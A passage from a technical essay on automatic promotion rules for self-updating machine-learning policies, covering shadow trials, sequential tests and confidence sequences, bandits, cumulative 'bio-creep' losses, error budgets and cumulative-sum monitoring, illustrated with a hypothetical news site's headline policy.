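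The learned policies outperformed the hand-written rules they replaced. One reduced the data that a video cache failed to supply at peak traffic by 9.1%, and another cut the average response time of a flight search by 25%. Golovin and colleagues don't report how many policies the requirements rejected or whether the rejections were right, so the results are little evidence of how well the promotion rule itself works. They also state that the service is not meant for decisions with high individual stakes, such as choosing medical treatments, because a policy that is still learning the effects of its actions can't avoid sometimes exceeding its limits.

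### Shadow Before Swap: a week's trial on new data

*Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (Dutta, 2026) reports what a promotion rule rejected and how much the rejections were worth. The models forecast whether the price of a cryptocurrency contract will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next five minutes. The price moves the same way whichever model is in service, so a shadow run is a valid test.

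The champion in this system keeps updating its last layer between full retrainings as outcomes arrive. A challenger that outperforms last month's copy of the champion may therefore still perform worse than the current one. Dutta's method, Shadow Before Swap, addresses this in four steps.

1. Copy the champion in full, including its running averages and the forecasts still waiting for an outcome.
2. Retrain the copy on the previous 28 days of data.
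3. Run both models on the next week's data. Each continues to learn from outcomes as they arrive, but only the champion's forecasts are put to use.
4. At the end of the week, promote the challenger if its average error is lower by at least 0.0001. Otherwise, delete it.

The error for each forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better, and a model that gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third would score 1.099.

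Dutta replayed 48 weeks of data from the exchange Binance (August 2025 to July 2026), using eight cryptocurrencies, two types of contract and three random starting points. This produced 528 challengers, and the rule promoted 114 of them. Dutta had chosen the rule using data from an earlier 26 weeks and did not change it afterwards. The table compares the rule with three alternatives.

| Alternative | What it does | Error reduction with Shadow Before Swap | 95% interval |
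|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar replacement | Puts every retrained model into service immediately | 0.147% | 0.114% to 0.175% |
| Blind promotion | Waits a week, then promotes every challenger | 0.076% | 0.052% to 0.098% |
| No refitting | Keeps the champion, which still adjusts its last layer | 0.043% | 0.030% to 0.055% |

The comparison with blind promotion is the most informative because both methods wait a week and differ only in whether they use the trial's result. The figures also imply that promoting every retrained model was worse than never retraining, and that retraining helped only when the rule could reject the failures.

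The gains are small. The champion without refitting had an error of about 1.063, which was 0.036 better than guessing. Shadow Before Swap reduced that error by 0.00046, a little over 1% of the champion's advantage over guessing. Dutta estimates that it would produce about 200 more correct high-confidence forecasts per million opportunities than calendar replacement.

The exact threshold hardly mattered. In complete replays, raising it from zero to 0.0005 cut the number of promotions from 122 to 97 but barely changed the gains. In the second 26 weeks, the model that did better in the trial also did better over the following three weeks in only 74% of cases.

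A deliberately difficult test gives a stronger reason to use such a rule. Dutta applied the same retraining recipe to a different type of neural network, where it worked badly. The retrained models looked good on held-out data and then failed on the data that followed, so a rule based on held-out data alone would have accepted many of them. Calendar replacement ended with an average error of 12.7 and blind promotion with 15.9, both far worse than guessing. Shadow Before Swap rejected 236 of 240 challengers and ended with an average error of 1.0714, compared with 1.0712 for no refitting.

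All of these results come from replaying historical data from one kind of market, mostly on one exchange. The cryptocurrencies often move together, so 528 challengers provide much less evidence than 528 independent trials would, which is why Dutta bases the intervals on variation between weeks. No money changed hands, and the forecasts could not affect the prices. The test therefore can't show how well the method would work for a policy that affects its own data, such as one that chooses headlines.

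### SIFT: a frozen set with a veto

*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen set in the promotion rule for SIFT, a system that sorts business documents. A classifier that is cheap to run labels most pages and passes uncertain ones to a large language model. SIFT then retrains the classifier on the language model's answers, so if the language model makes a systematic mistake, the classifier learns it.

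SIFT promotes a challenger only if it passes two checks. First, its F1 must be no lower than the current model's on any label the owner has listed as critical, such as "non-disclosure agreement". F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the pages with that label and rarely applies it to other pages. Second, the challenger must do no worse than the current model on a frozen set of examples that never enter the training data.

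Răduță and colleagues tested the first check on news articles, with "Business" as the critical label. The original model had an F1 of 0.609. Two models retrained on labels from two different language models reached about 0.69, and the rule accepted both. The team then trained a third model after giving 60% of the business articles a wrong label. Its F1 was 0.345, and the rule blocked it.

Three candidates are very few, and almost any check would detect a drop that large. The test also didn't cover the case the team designed the frozen set for, where the training data gradually shift and a challenger looks good only on the shifted data. Răduță and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a frozen set can't block a challenger for doing worse on a new type of document missing from the set. If the language model and the people who chose the frozen set share a blind spot, both checks will miss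 it.

The idea is harder to apply to headlines, because no single headline is the right answer for a given visitor. The news site could still keep a frozen set of clearly wrong choices, such as showing a graphic crime report to a reader registered as a child, and reject any challenger that makes any of them.

### Why repeated looks cause false promotions

Shadow Before Swap compares the two models once, at the end of the week. The news site could instead check the results after every click and put a clearly better challenger into service sooner, but checking this often with an ordinary test leads to many false promotions.

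A 5% test has a 5% error rate only if someone checks it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. As data accumulate, the measured difference between two equally good policies drifts by chance, so each extra look increases the probability of finding it beyond the threshold at least once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the probability of at least one false result when researchers repeat a 5% test at regular intervals.

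| Number of looks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false result | 5% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

About half of these errors favour the challenger. So with five looks, a challenger that is no better than the champion has about a 7% chance of promotion instead of 2.5%. With unlimited looks, a false result is eventually certain.

Pocock keeps the overall error rate at 5% by using a stricter significance level at each look, 1.58% for five looks and about 1% for ten. In one lymphoma trial, 31 of 59 patients responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to another. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level in a single test, but it was not significant as the last of five planned looks. Pocock calls the result "interesting but inconclusive".

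The number of looks has to be fixed in advance. That works for a committee that meets twice a year, and would work for a site that checks a challenger once a day for a week, but not for a program that checks constantly and may need to keep a test running.

### Confidence sequences

With a confidence sequence, the site doesn't need to plan when to check the results. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true difference at one sample size chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of ranges, recalculated as data arrive, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true difference. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs ranges that narrow towards zero width and remain valid however long the test runs. The site can promote the challenger as soon as the whole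 range lies above zero, and otherwise continue the test.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) explains the guarantee with a betting game. Traffic is split evenly between the two policies, and a gambler starts with $1. Before each click, the gambler stakes 2% of the money on the click coming from the challenger's arm. A click there multiplies the money by 1.02, and a click in the champion's arm multiplies it by 0.98. If the policies are equally good, the next click is equally likely to come from either arm, so the gambler's expected money stays at $1. The chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the game lasts. The site can therefore check after every click and promote the challenger when the money reaches $20. An equal or worse challenger has at most a 5% chance of ever being promoted.

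If the challenger is really 4% better, about 51% of clicks come from its arm, and the gambler's money typically reaches $20 after about 15,600 clicks, or a little over seven hours. The 2% stake suits an advantage of that size, but if the challenger is only 1% better, a gambler with the same stake slowly goes broke. A practical method has to learn the right stake from the data, which is one reason for the longer wait. To get a full range, the method runs a similar game against every possible value of the difference and keeps the values against which the gambler hasn't yet won.

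Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, added confidence sequences to Adobe's testing service. To detect a difference of a given size equally often, a confidence sequence needed two to three times as many observations as a single test planned for that size. At that ratio, an even split at the news site would need three to four and a half days to detect a 2% difference, instead of one and a half. An arm receiving 1% of traffic would need two and a half to four months, instead of 38 days.

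A confidence sequence can finish before a single test when the challenger's advantage is larger than planned. If the site plans a single test for a 2% difference and the challenger is actually 4% better, the single test still runs for the full day and a half, while a confidence sequence would usually finish in about a day. If the site knows when the test must end and needs to check the results only a few times, a method with planned checks, such as Pocock's, is better. In Adobe's simulations, a method of that kind detected real differences more often than any other method that kept the error rate at 5%.

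Maharaj and colleagues also reanalysed 2,089 real tests from Adobe's customers. An ordinary test, checked constantly, showed a difference in 901 of them, but the confidence sequence confirmed only 593. Some of the other 308 were probably real effects that needed more data, but an automatic rule would have acted on all of them. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, using a simulation in which every true difference was zero. Checking an ordinary test after every ten respondents produced far too many false positives, while the version designed for repeated checks kept the rate below 5%.

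Confidence sequences also work with logs. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas propose gated deployment, in which the challenger stays in a staging area while the champion's log accumulates. The system promotes the challenger when the range for its advantage lies entirely above zero and discards it when the range lies entirely below. In their test on recognising handwritten digits, this took 657 logged decisions, compared with 440 in a live test, but didn't expose anyone to an unproven policy. However, the challenger in this test was better by 17 percentage points, and the news site would be looking for differences of about a tenth of a point. Like replay, the method loses its guarantee when there is drift.

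Software companies already use such tests to make automatic decisions. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes one that Netflix uses as a gate in canary releases, where a new version serves a small share of traffic for a limited time. The 5% guarantee applies to one challenger at a time, so a site that tests a new challenger every day runs a new risk each day of promoting one by chance.

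### Letting a bandit algorithm share out the traffic

So far, each arm has kept a fixed share of traffic until the promotion decision. A bandit algorithm instead gradually sends more traffic to the policy versions that get more clicks. If the challenger is better, the site then misses fewer clicks during the test than it would if the challenger had a fixed 1% of traffic.

*Online Learning for Non-Stationary A/B Tests* (Muñoz Medina, Vassilvitskii and Yin, 2018) gives another reason to switch automatically. One version may be better during the day and another at night, but a promotion rule based on the daily average would choose the same version for both. The paper's algorithm keeps a running score for each version over many overlapping periods, short and long, and chooses the version with the clearest lead in any current period. It can therefore react to a recent change without discarding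 the longer record.

They tested the algorithm on two versions of a policy for setting minimum prices in advertising auctions, using data from four publishers. It earned more than a simple rule that follows the version with the best total so far, but mainly where the better version changed during the day. For two publishers, one version was consistently better and the algorithm roughly matched the simple rule. Using the algorithm also requires knowing what both versions would have earned at every step, which is possible in an auction with recorded bids but not with headlines.

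McClendon and colleagues compared bandits with ordinary tests for choosing between model versions, with mixed results. On census data, the ordinary test of the new model against the current one scored 0.657, while the three bandits scored between 0.612 and 0.642. On bank fraud data, the best method was epsilon-greedy, a bandit that usually picks the version with the best record and otherwise picks at random. It scored 0.069 on a measure suited to rare events, compared with 0.055 for the ordinary test and 0.052 for always deploying the newest model. Another bandit, which favours the versions it has tried least, went through the newer models one after another and scored only 0.053.

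The fraud experiment favoured methods that could return to an old version, because the team had deliberately made the later models overfit. Epsilon-greedy settled on the second model, while the ordinary test compared only the newest model with the current one. A promotion rule could get the same benefit by keeping a few former champions as challengers. The bandits earned a point when the score rose from one batch of data to the next, so a consistently good model earned no more than a consistently bad one. A better reward might have changed the ranking.

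Shifting traffic also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose two policies both get a click rate of 4% on Friday and 6% on Saturday, and the bandit gives the challenger 10% of traffic on Friday and 90% on Saturday. If both days have the same number of visits, the challenger's overall click rate is 5.8% and the champion's is 4.2%, even though the policies perform equally well. The site can correct for this by comparing the policies within each day or by weighting each visit by the inverse of its assignment probability. Weighting requires the site to record that probability too.

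A bandit shifts traffic toward whichever version earns more reward, even when the reward is a poor measure of quality. With queries or revenue as the reward, it would have sent more and more traffic to the buggy version of Bing. It also reacts to whichever rewards arrive first, which is a problem if the outcome that matters takes weeks. Bandits are most useful for choosing among many short-lived versions, such as headlines, when the reward arrives quickly and a wrong choice does little harm. For a policy that will serve most of the traffic and become the starting point for later versions, a fixed arm and a test that allows repeated looks are safer, even though the site loses some clicks while it waits.

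## How accepted updates can add up to a loss

A promotion rule that works well for one challenger can still let a policy get steadily worse over many updates. If the champion has already lost some quality, the next challenger only has to match that lower level. This gradual decline through a series of updates that each passed their own test is called bio-creep.

The word "biocreep" comes from drug research, as Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than the standard one. If a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the standard in the next trial, effectiveness can fall with each generation. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of the standard drug's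 effect. If three successive drugs each preserved exactly half of the previous drug's effect, the third would have an eighth of the original effect.

### Twelve small losses

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and its promotion rule accepts any new version that is at most 0.5 percentage points less accurate than the current one. After twelve updates that each use the whole margin, accuracy is 84%. The classifier has lost 6 points without breaking the rule. If the rule compares every new version with the original instead, accuracy can't fall below 89.5%, however many updates there are. (Both figures ignore measurement error.)

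The news site's rule with a 1% tolerance margin has the same weakness, because it accepts half of the challengers that are 1% worse than the current champion. If every daily challenger were 1% worse, the site would promote about 15 of them in a month and lose 14% of its clicks. But if challengers were 1% better as often as 1% worse, the click rate would rise, because the rule accepts 99% of the better ones. Bio-creep therefore occurs only when challengers tend to be worse, for example because a logging fault affects every training run or because the owner keeps simplifying the model to save money.

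In *OmniPilot*, Balamurugan and Bush (2026) describe a deployed system that advises users of a computing cluster at Harvard on which processors to use for running a language model. The system predicts how fast each configuration will generate text, and it retrains as results come in. A retrained model replaces the current one if its average prediction error is no more than 0.5 percentage points higher and it was trained on at least as many runs. In the one replacement they observed, the training data grew from 447 runs to 460 and the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%.

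This doesn't show that the new model was worse. The added data included longer inputs and heavier loads than before, and the earlier model's predictions for such cases had been wrong by 24 to 32%. A model that covers harder cases can have a higher average error and still be more useful. To find out whether the new model was worse, the system would have to score both models on the same runs.

The promotion did raise the highest error the rule would accept, though, from 6.39% to 6.69%. Twelve promotions, each at the limit, would take the error from 5.89% to 11.89%. Balamurugan and Bush present their single promotion as a demonstration of the mechanism and do not claim a trend.

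### Losses without a margin

A rule with no tolerance margin can also let losses accumulate, because it sometimes promotes a challenger by chance. Suppose the news site updates every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year, and its test passes 5% of challengers that are exactly as good as the champion. If none of the year's challengers is an improvement, the site still promotes about 88 of them.

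Those 88 promotions don't reduce clicks if the challengers are as good as the champion. If each challenger is 1% worse than the champion it faces, about 1.5% of them pass a five-hour test with an equal split of traffic. That results in 26 promotions a year, which together lower the click rate by 23%.

If each unacceptable version has a probability *η* of passing, the chance that at least one of *G* such versions passes is 1 − (1 − *η*)^*G* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026, *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*). If *η* is 5%, this chance exceeds one half when *G* reaches 14.

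In practice some challengers are real improvements, so it also matters what share of the promoted ones are not. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured this share on five collections of prediction tasks. The simplest rule picked the best of several candidate changes on a set of validation data and accepted it if it beat the current model on those same data. When the accepted changes were scored on records set aside from the start, between 12.5% and 25.6% of them were no improvement. The share was 38 to 64% among accepted changes that had gained half a point or less on the validation data, and at most 4% among those that had gained more than two points.

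Sunaryono's stricter rule uses one set of data to choose a change and another to evaluate it. It accepts the change only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less in every collection. The average gain per accepted update was 1.8 to 3.1 times as large, but the rule accepts fewer updates, so the total gain may not be larger.

### Approval policies for medical software

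*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) is the most detailed analysis of bio-creep in software. It examines automatic rules for approving updates to diagnostic software when the manufacturer may propose any change, including a harmful one.

At each step, the manufacturer proposes a new model, and the rule tests it on patient data collected after the proposal. It measures sensitivity, the share of sick people the model identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

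Two of the rules, "Reset" and "Baseline", simply use a 5% error rate for every test, with no allowance for the number of tests. Reset tests each proposal against the most recently approved model, and Baseline tests it against the original.

The rule aACP-BAC limits the bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any model approved earlier, so a series of small losses counts as an error if they add up to an unacceptable loss. To be approved, a proposal must pass a test against every earlier approved model. The rule runs these tests from the oldest model to the newest and stops at the first failure, so the extra comparisons don't increase the risk of a false approval. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 steps. Each proposal uses part of this allowance,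 which becomes available again once the proposal has left the window.

The other rule with error control, aACP-BABR, gives more leeway to manufacturers whose models improve. A model becomes a benchmark when it proves better than the previous one, and each new benchmark increases the allowance for later tests. Ordinary approvals don't increase it. If they did, a manufacturer could build up an allowance by switching back and forth between two equally good models.

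The table gives sensitivity in four of the simulations. Specificity followed a similar pattern. The first two columns show the sensitivity of the model in use at the end, and the last two show the average over the whole simulation, which also depends on how quickly the rule approved improvements.

| Rule | Proposals slowly get worse (final) | Proposals get better and worse in turn (final) | Retraining on growing data (average) | Every proposal much better (average) |
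|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, each proposal made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. The Reset test approved about nine updates over 200 steps, and both measures fell by 7 points. The other tests prevented almost all of this decline.

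The second simulation shows the weakness of a fixed reference. The proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately got worse and better. Once the approved model was much better than the original, Baseline accepted almost any proposal that still beat the original, including some that were much worse than the current model. It approved about 42 updates, compared with two or three under Reset and the rules with error control.

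Feng and colleagues conclude that error control prevents bio-creep without a large sacrifice. That is fair if the alternative is Reset, which was only 1.4 to 1.8 points ahead on average in the last two columns. But approving everything was nearly 10 points ahead when retraining reliably helped. In that simulation, every rule that allowed updates ended with almost equally good models, so the gap came from how long error control took to approve them.

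The guarantee also covers only a limited period, because a rule that had to limit bad approvals forever would use up its allowance for them and approve hardly anything. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule approving updates in between.

### When the data shift

These guarantees assume that a model that was better in the test will still be better afterwards. During the Olympics, a challenger that favours sport might beat the news site's champion. A week later the games are over and the site has a worse policy. A stricter significance level wouldn't have prevented this, because the test result was correct at the time.

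Feng and colleagues simulated such a case with proposals that were worse on average but better at certain times. aACP-BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, versus 77.3% with no updates. When conditions changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same, the rule still controlled its error rate. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using either rule with error control.

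The follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), also lets the software abstain, for example by referring a patient to a doctor. Abstaining incurs a known, fixed loss. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from always abstaining to adopting every new model at once. After each batch of results, it gives more weight to the strategies with lower recent losses, and its decisions follow the weighted mix. If every model starts to fail, the weight moves towards abstaining.

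Feng proves that, with suitable settings, the average loss stays below the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin, if the data don't shift too far between steps. No single strategy was best in all four simulations, which had different patterns of change, but a version with twelve strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy in each.

Tests on real records showed that refusing all updates is not safe either. A model that predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews was wrong by 0.85 stars on average when it was new and by 1.15 stars ten years later. Testing each update against the loss assigned to abstaining gave the best results on the reviews, and Feng's method did almost as well. On intensive-care records, where conditions changed slowly, approving every retrained model gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for Feng's method.

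For the news site, abstaining could mean showing the editors' first choice. But the method needs the right answer for every case, and Feng excludes software that predicts a treatment's effect because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. The site has the same problem because it can't observe how a reader would have responded to a different headline, so it would have to use estimates from its log. The guarantee also applies to the average over the whole period, so one week can be bad if the others are good enough.

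### Lucky runs that become the baseline

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports a related problem in a system that automates research on recommenders at the Chinese company NetEase. Software agents propose changes to the recommender in a gaming app, write the code, train the model and score it on past data. If the score beats the current baseline by a set amount and no protected measure falls too far, the system adds the change to the baseline code, and later experiments build on it.

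A single run can decide whether the system accepts a change. Suppose the baseline scores 0.700 on average, but identical runs differ by about 0.001. A change that does nothing may score 0.701 in a lucky run and become part of the baseline. The system records each accepted change as a gain, so the record shows steady progress even if the recommender hasn't improved. A lucky run can also get a slightly harmful change accepted, and the system then compares later changes with a worse baseline. Zhang and colleagues call this the KEEP ratchet, after the system's label for an accepted change.

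The analysis covered 1,586 completed evaluations. Records of the thresholds in use were incomplete, so it used an improvement of 0.001 as a common reference. The middle half of the measured differences spanned about 0.0012, so the reference was smaller than the ordinary spread of results. The system had accepted about 70 changes. Its software could raise the threshold when identical runs varied a lot, but this option was switched off.

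Nobody can tell how many of the 70 were lucky, because the team hadn't repeated enough identical runs to measure the noise. The spread also includes real differences between changes. Some of the system's work was clearly useful, since nine launches based on it showed gains in live tests. Engineers chose which changes went into those tests and approved each launch, so Zhang and colleagues expect the ratchet to waste experiments rather than harm users. With a self-updating policy, no engineer makes those decisions, so a change that scored well by luck would go straight into service.

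They recommend repeating a successful run before changing the baseline, and leaving the baseline alone if the noise is unknown. A promising change can be stored in the meantime. They haven't tested these safeguards, but a second run takes little time compared with months of experiments built on a false gain.

### A moving reference and a fixed one

A promotion rule can compare each update with both the current version and a fixed reference. Comparing with the current version encourages improvement but lets small losses add up. The fixed reference limits the total loss, though it becomes too easy to beat if used alone. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes accepting an update only if it improves on the current version in at least one main measure and is no more than a set margin below a fixed reference in any protected measure.

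The fixed reference will eventually need replacing. Lonkar requires a "bridge test" between the old reference and the new one, and the losses allowed in these tests add up. If the owner replaces the reference four times a year with a 0.5-point margin each time, the replacements can lose 2 points, and the policy in use can be another 0.5 points below the latest reference, for a total loss of 2.5 points. If the reference moved at every update, daily updates could lose the same 2.5 points in five days. Lonkar supports the proposal with proofs and a simulation, but not with evidence from a deployed system.

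The owner can also raise the reference whenever a champion proves clearly better, which avoids the failure of Baseline. At the news site, the editors' first choice could be the fixed reference, like the placebo in a drug trial. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo-controlled trials, because comparing a new drug only with the latest one can hide a gradual loss.

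Another option is a total budget for tolerated losses, which *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) mentions but does not test. The owner might allow a loss of 2 points a year and subtract each accepted drop from that allowance. Once the budget is gone, only updates with no measured loss can pass. But small drops are hard to measure, so the running total may be wrong.

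### A budget for errors

An error budget limits the chance of a false promotion over the whole sequence of updates. Sun and colleagues give the first update 61% of the budget, the second 15% and the third 7%. Update number *r* gets a share proportional to 1 ÷ *r*². The shares never add up to more than 100%, so the limit holds for any number of updates.

They tested this on two automated data analysts, one that judges whether two drug products are equivalent and one that decides whether to launch product features. A language model proposed ten successive updates to each. The analysts were supposed to reach a false positive at most 5% of the time. Without checks on the updates, the rate reached 9.8% for the drug analyst and 18.3% for the launch analyst. With the error budget, it stayed below 5% for both. The best valid updates would have given each analyst a certain ability to detect real effects,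 and under the error budget the drug analyst kept 82% of that ability and the launch analyst kept 96%.

Sun and colleagues could simulate as many test cases as they needed, but the news site has to collect real visits. If it wants at most a 5% chance of any false promotion in a year of daily updates and divides that 5% equally among the tests, each test has an error rate of about 0.014% and needs a little over three times as much data as a test with a 5% error rate. With traffic split equally, detecting a challenger that is 2% better would take nearly four days instead of just over one, so the site could not finish a test every day.

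Tolerated losses can add up even under an error budget. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, spreads one error budget over an unlimited series of updates and certifies that each one loses less than a set tolerance against the policy it replaces. Even if every certificate is correct, twelve updates with a tolerance of 0.5 points each can together lose almost 6 points. A rule with a tolerance margin therefore also needs to compare each update with a fixed reference.

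### Older versions and fewer updates

Comparing the champion with a much older version makes an accumulated loss easier to detect. At the news site, detecting a 0.5% drop in clicks with a 1% arm takes 602 days. Twelve such drops add up to about 6%, which takes about four days to detect with the same arm. The comparison works only while the older version still suits current conditions.

Making fewer updates reduces both tolerated losses and false promotions. With monthly updates, the news site would have 12 chances a year to make a mistake instead of 365, and 30 days of data for each test. A test with an equal split could then detect a difference of about 0.45%, compared with 2.4% using one day of data. Skipping updates can even improve results, as it did in Dutta's cryptocurrency replays.

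The loss from updating less often depends on how fast a policy goes stale. MSN's policies went stale within days, so updating them monthly would lose far more than a few bad promotions would. A lender whose customers change slowly could wait a month and lose little.

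## Detecting a slow decline in the measures that matter

Comparing the champion with a much older version can reveal a loss that no single update test would detect. But the site first needs a reason to make that comparison, so it also has to monitor its results over months.

A slow decline is a lasting fall in a measure's average, too small on any one day to stand out from ordinary variation. It can be a gradual slide or one small step down. A sudden fault, such as a broken click counter, is easier to recognise because the measure drops sharply within hours. A seasonal fall reverses by itself, as when readers return from August holidays, and figures from earlier years help to identify it. A market-wide fall, such as one caused by readers moving to video apps, affects every policy the site could use. To distinguish it from a worsening policy, the site has to run another policy over the same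 period.

### Why recent days make a poor baseline

Suppose the news site's daily click rate averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points after correcting for the day of the week. At a million visits a day, chance alone accounts for only about 0.02 points, so most of the variation comes from changes in the news.

Now suppose the click rate falls gradually from 5% to 4.5% over 100 days. By the end, the site is losing 5,000 clicks a day. The average daily drop is only 0.005 percentage points, but the difference between two consecutive days has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, nearly 30 times as much. Comparing each day with the previous one is therefore almost useless for detecting the decline.

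Comparing each day with the average of the previous 28 days reduces the noise, but the baseline falls along with the click rate. The days in the average are, on average, about two weeks old, so the baseline stays only about 0.07 points above the current rate, however long the decline continues. A fixed baseline of 5% would show the full gap of 0.5 points by day 100. A moving baseline also hides a single sudden drop after 28 days, because by then it contains only days from after the drop.

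A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date too. When replacing it, the site should record the difference between the old and new baselines so that earlier losses stay visible.

### The cumulative sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test that adds up small shortfalls until the total is too large to plausibly be due to chance. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) derives the test from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one explanation than under another. Here the ratio compares the explanation that the mean of the daily values is still 5% with the explanation that it has fallen by half a standard deviation, to 4.95%. This assumes that the daily values are independent and normally distributed.

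1. **Measure the shortfall.** For each day, calculate *z* = (5% − the day's click rate) ÷ 0.1 points. The average of *z* is 0 before the fall and 0.5 after it.
2. **Compare the explanations for one day.** The likelihood ratio is exp(−(*z* − 0.5)²/2) ÷ exp(−*z*²/2), which simplifies to exp(0.5 × (*z* − 0.25)).
3. **Combine the days.** The ratios for independent days multiply, so their logarithms add up to 0.5 times the sum of (*z* − 0.25). The factor of 0.5 only changes the scale, so the site can drop it. The 0.25 is the allowance, which is half the size of the fall that the test looks for.
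4. **Never go below zero.** A good spring would produce a large negative total, and a decline that began in summer would have to cancel it before the total could rise. Page's test avoids this by restarting from zero whenever the total would become negative.

The daily calculation is therefore

score today = the larger of 0 and (score yesterday + *z* − 0.25),

and the test raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, here 8.01. Without the restart, as Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control*, the sum wanders with growing variance even when nothing has changed.

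Here are six invented days.

| Day | Click rate | Shortfall *z* | *z* − 0.25 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90% | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 5.10% | −1.0 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.92% | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4.88% | 1.2 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 5.02% | −0.2 | −0.45 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 4.86% | 1.4 | 1.15 | 2.20 |

None of these days is unusual by itself. If the mean has fallen to 4.95%, the score rises by about 0.25 a day on average. Otherwise, it tends to fall back to zero.

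### How long an alarm takes

The average run length is the mean number of observations before a monitoring rule raises an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real fall.

A common alternative to Page's test is the three-sigma rule, which raises an alarm when a single day's value is more than three standard deviations below the baseline. At the news site, the threshold is a click rate of 4.7%. On a normal day the probability of an alarm is 0.00135, so a false alarm occurs about once every 741 days. If the mean falls by half a standard deviation, the probability rises to 0.0062, and the average wait for an alarm is 161 days.

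For the cumulative sum test, Maghsoodloo gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

average run length = (exp(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1) ÷ 2*d*².

Here *d* is the actual fall minus the allowance, in standard deviations, and *b* is the threshold plus 1.166. With no fall, *d* is −0.25 and *b* is 9.176, so the formula gives 742 days. After a fall of half a standard deviation, *d* is 0.25 and the formula gives 29 days. The table gives the results for other falls.

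| Fall in the mean (standard deviations) | Cumulative sum test | Three-sigma rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 742 days | 741 days |
| 0.25 | 84 days | 336 days |
| 0.5 | 29 days | 161 days |
| 1 | 11 days | 44 days |
| 2 | 5 days | 6 days |
| 3 | 3 days | 2 days |

With a fall of half a standard deviation, the site loses 500 clicks a day. On average, it loses about 14,500 clicks before the cumulative sum test raises an alarm and about 80,000 before the three-sigma rule does. The three-sigma rule has about a 10% chance of taking more than a year to raise an alarm. In the 100-day slide, the cumulative sum test would typically raise an alarm after about three weeks, when the click rate has fallen by 0.1 points.

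The three-sigma rule is faster for very large drops, so it makes sense to use both, although that produces more false alarms.

### Weighted averages

An exponentially weighted average is another way to combine evidence from many days:

average today = *w* × today's value + (1 − *w*) × yesterday's average.

If *w* is 0.2, today's value counts for 20% of the average, yesterday's for 16% and the day before's for 13%. The test raises an alarm when this average is too far from a fixed baseline.

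*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares the weighted average with a cumulative sum test. Both methods test for shifts in either direction and raise a false alarm about once in 465 observations. After a shift of half a standard deviation, the weighted average takes 40 observations to raise an alarm and the cumulative sum takes 38. After a shift of one standard deviation, both take about 10.

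Increasing *w* to 0.4 makes the weighted average about as fast as the three-sigma rule at detecting a shift of three standard deviations. With the same rate of false alarms, it detects a half-deviation shift in 58 observations, compared with 155 for the three-sigma rule. The choice between a weighted average and a cumulative sum therefore matters little. The weighted average is easier to explain because it is an estimate of the current click rate. But it can't also serve as the baseline, because it would follow the decline, as the 28-day average does.

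### Correlated days, weekly cycles and uncertain baselines

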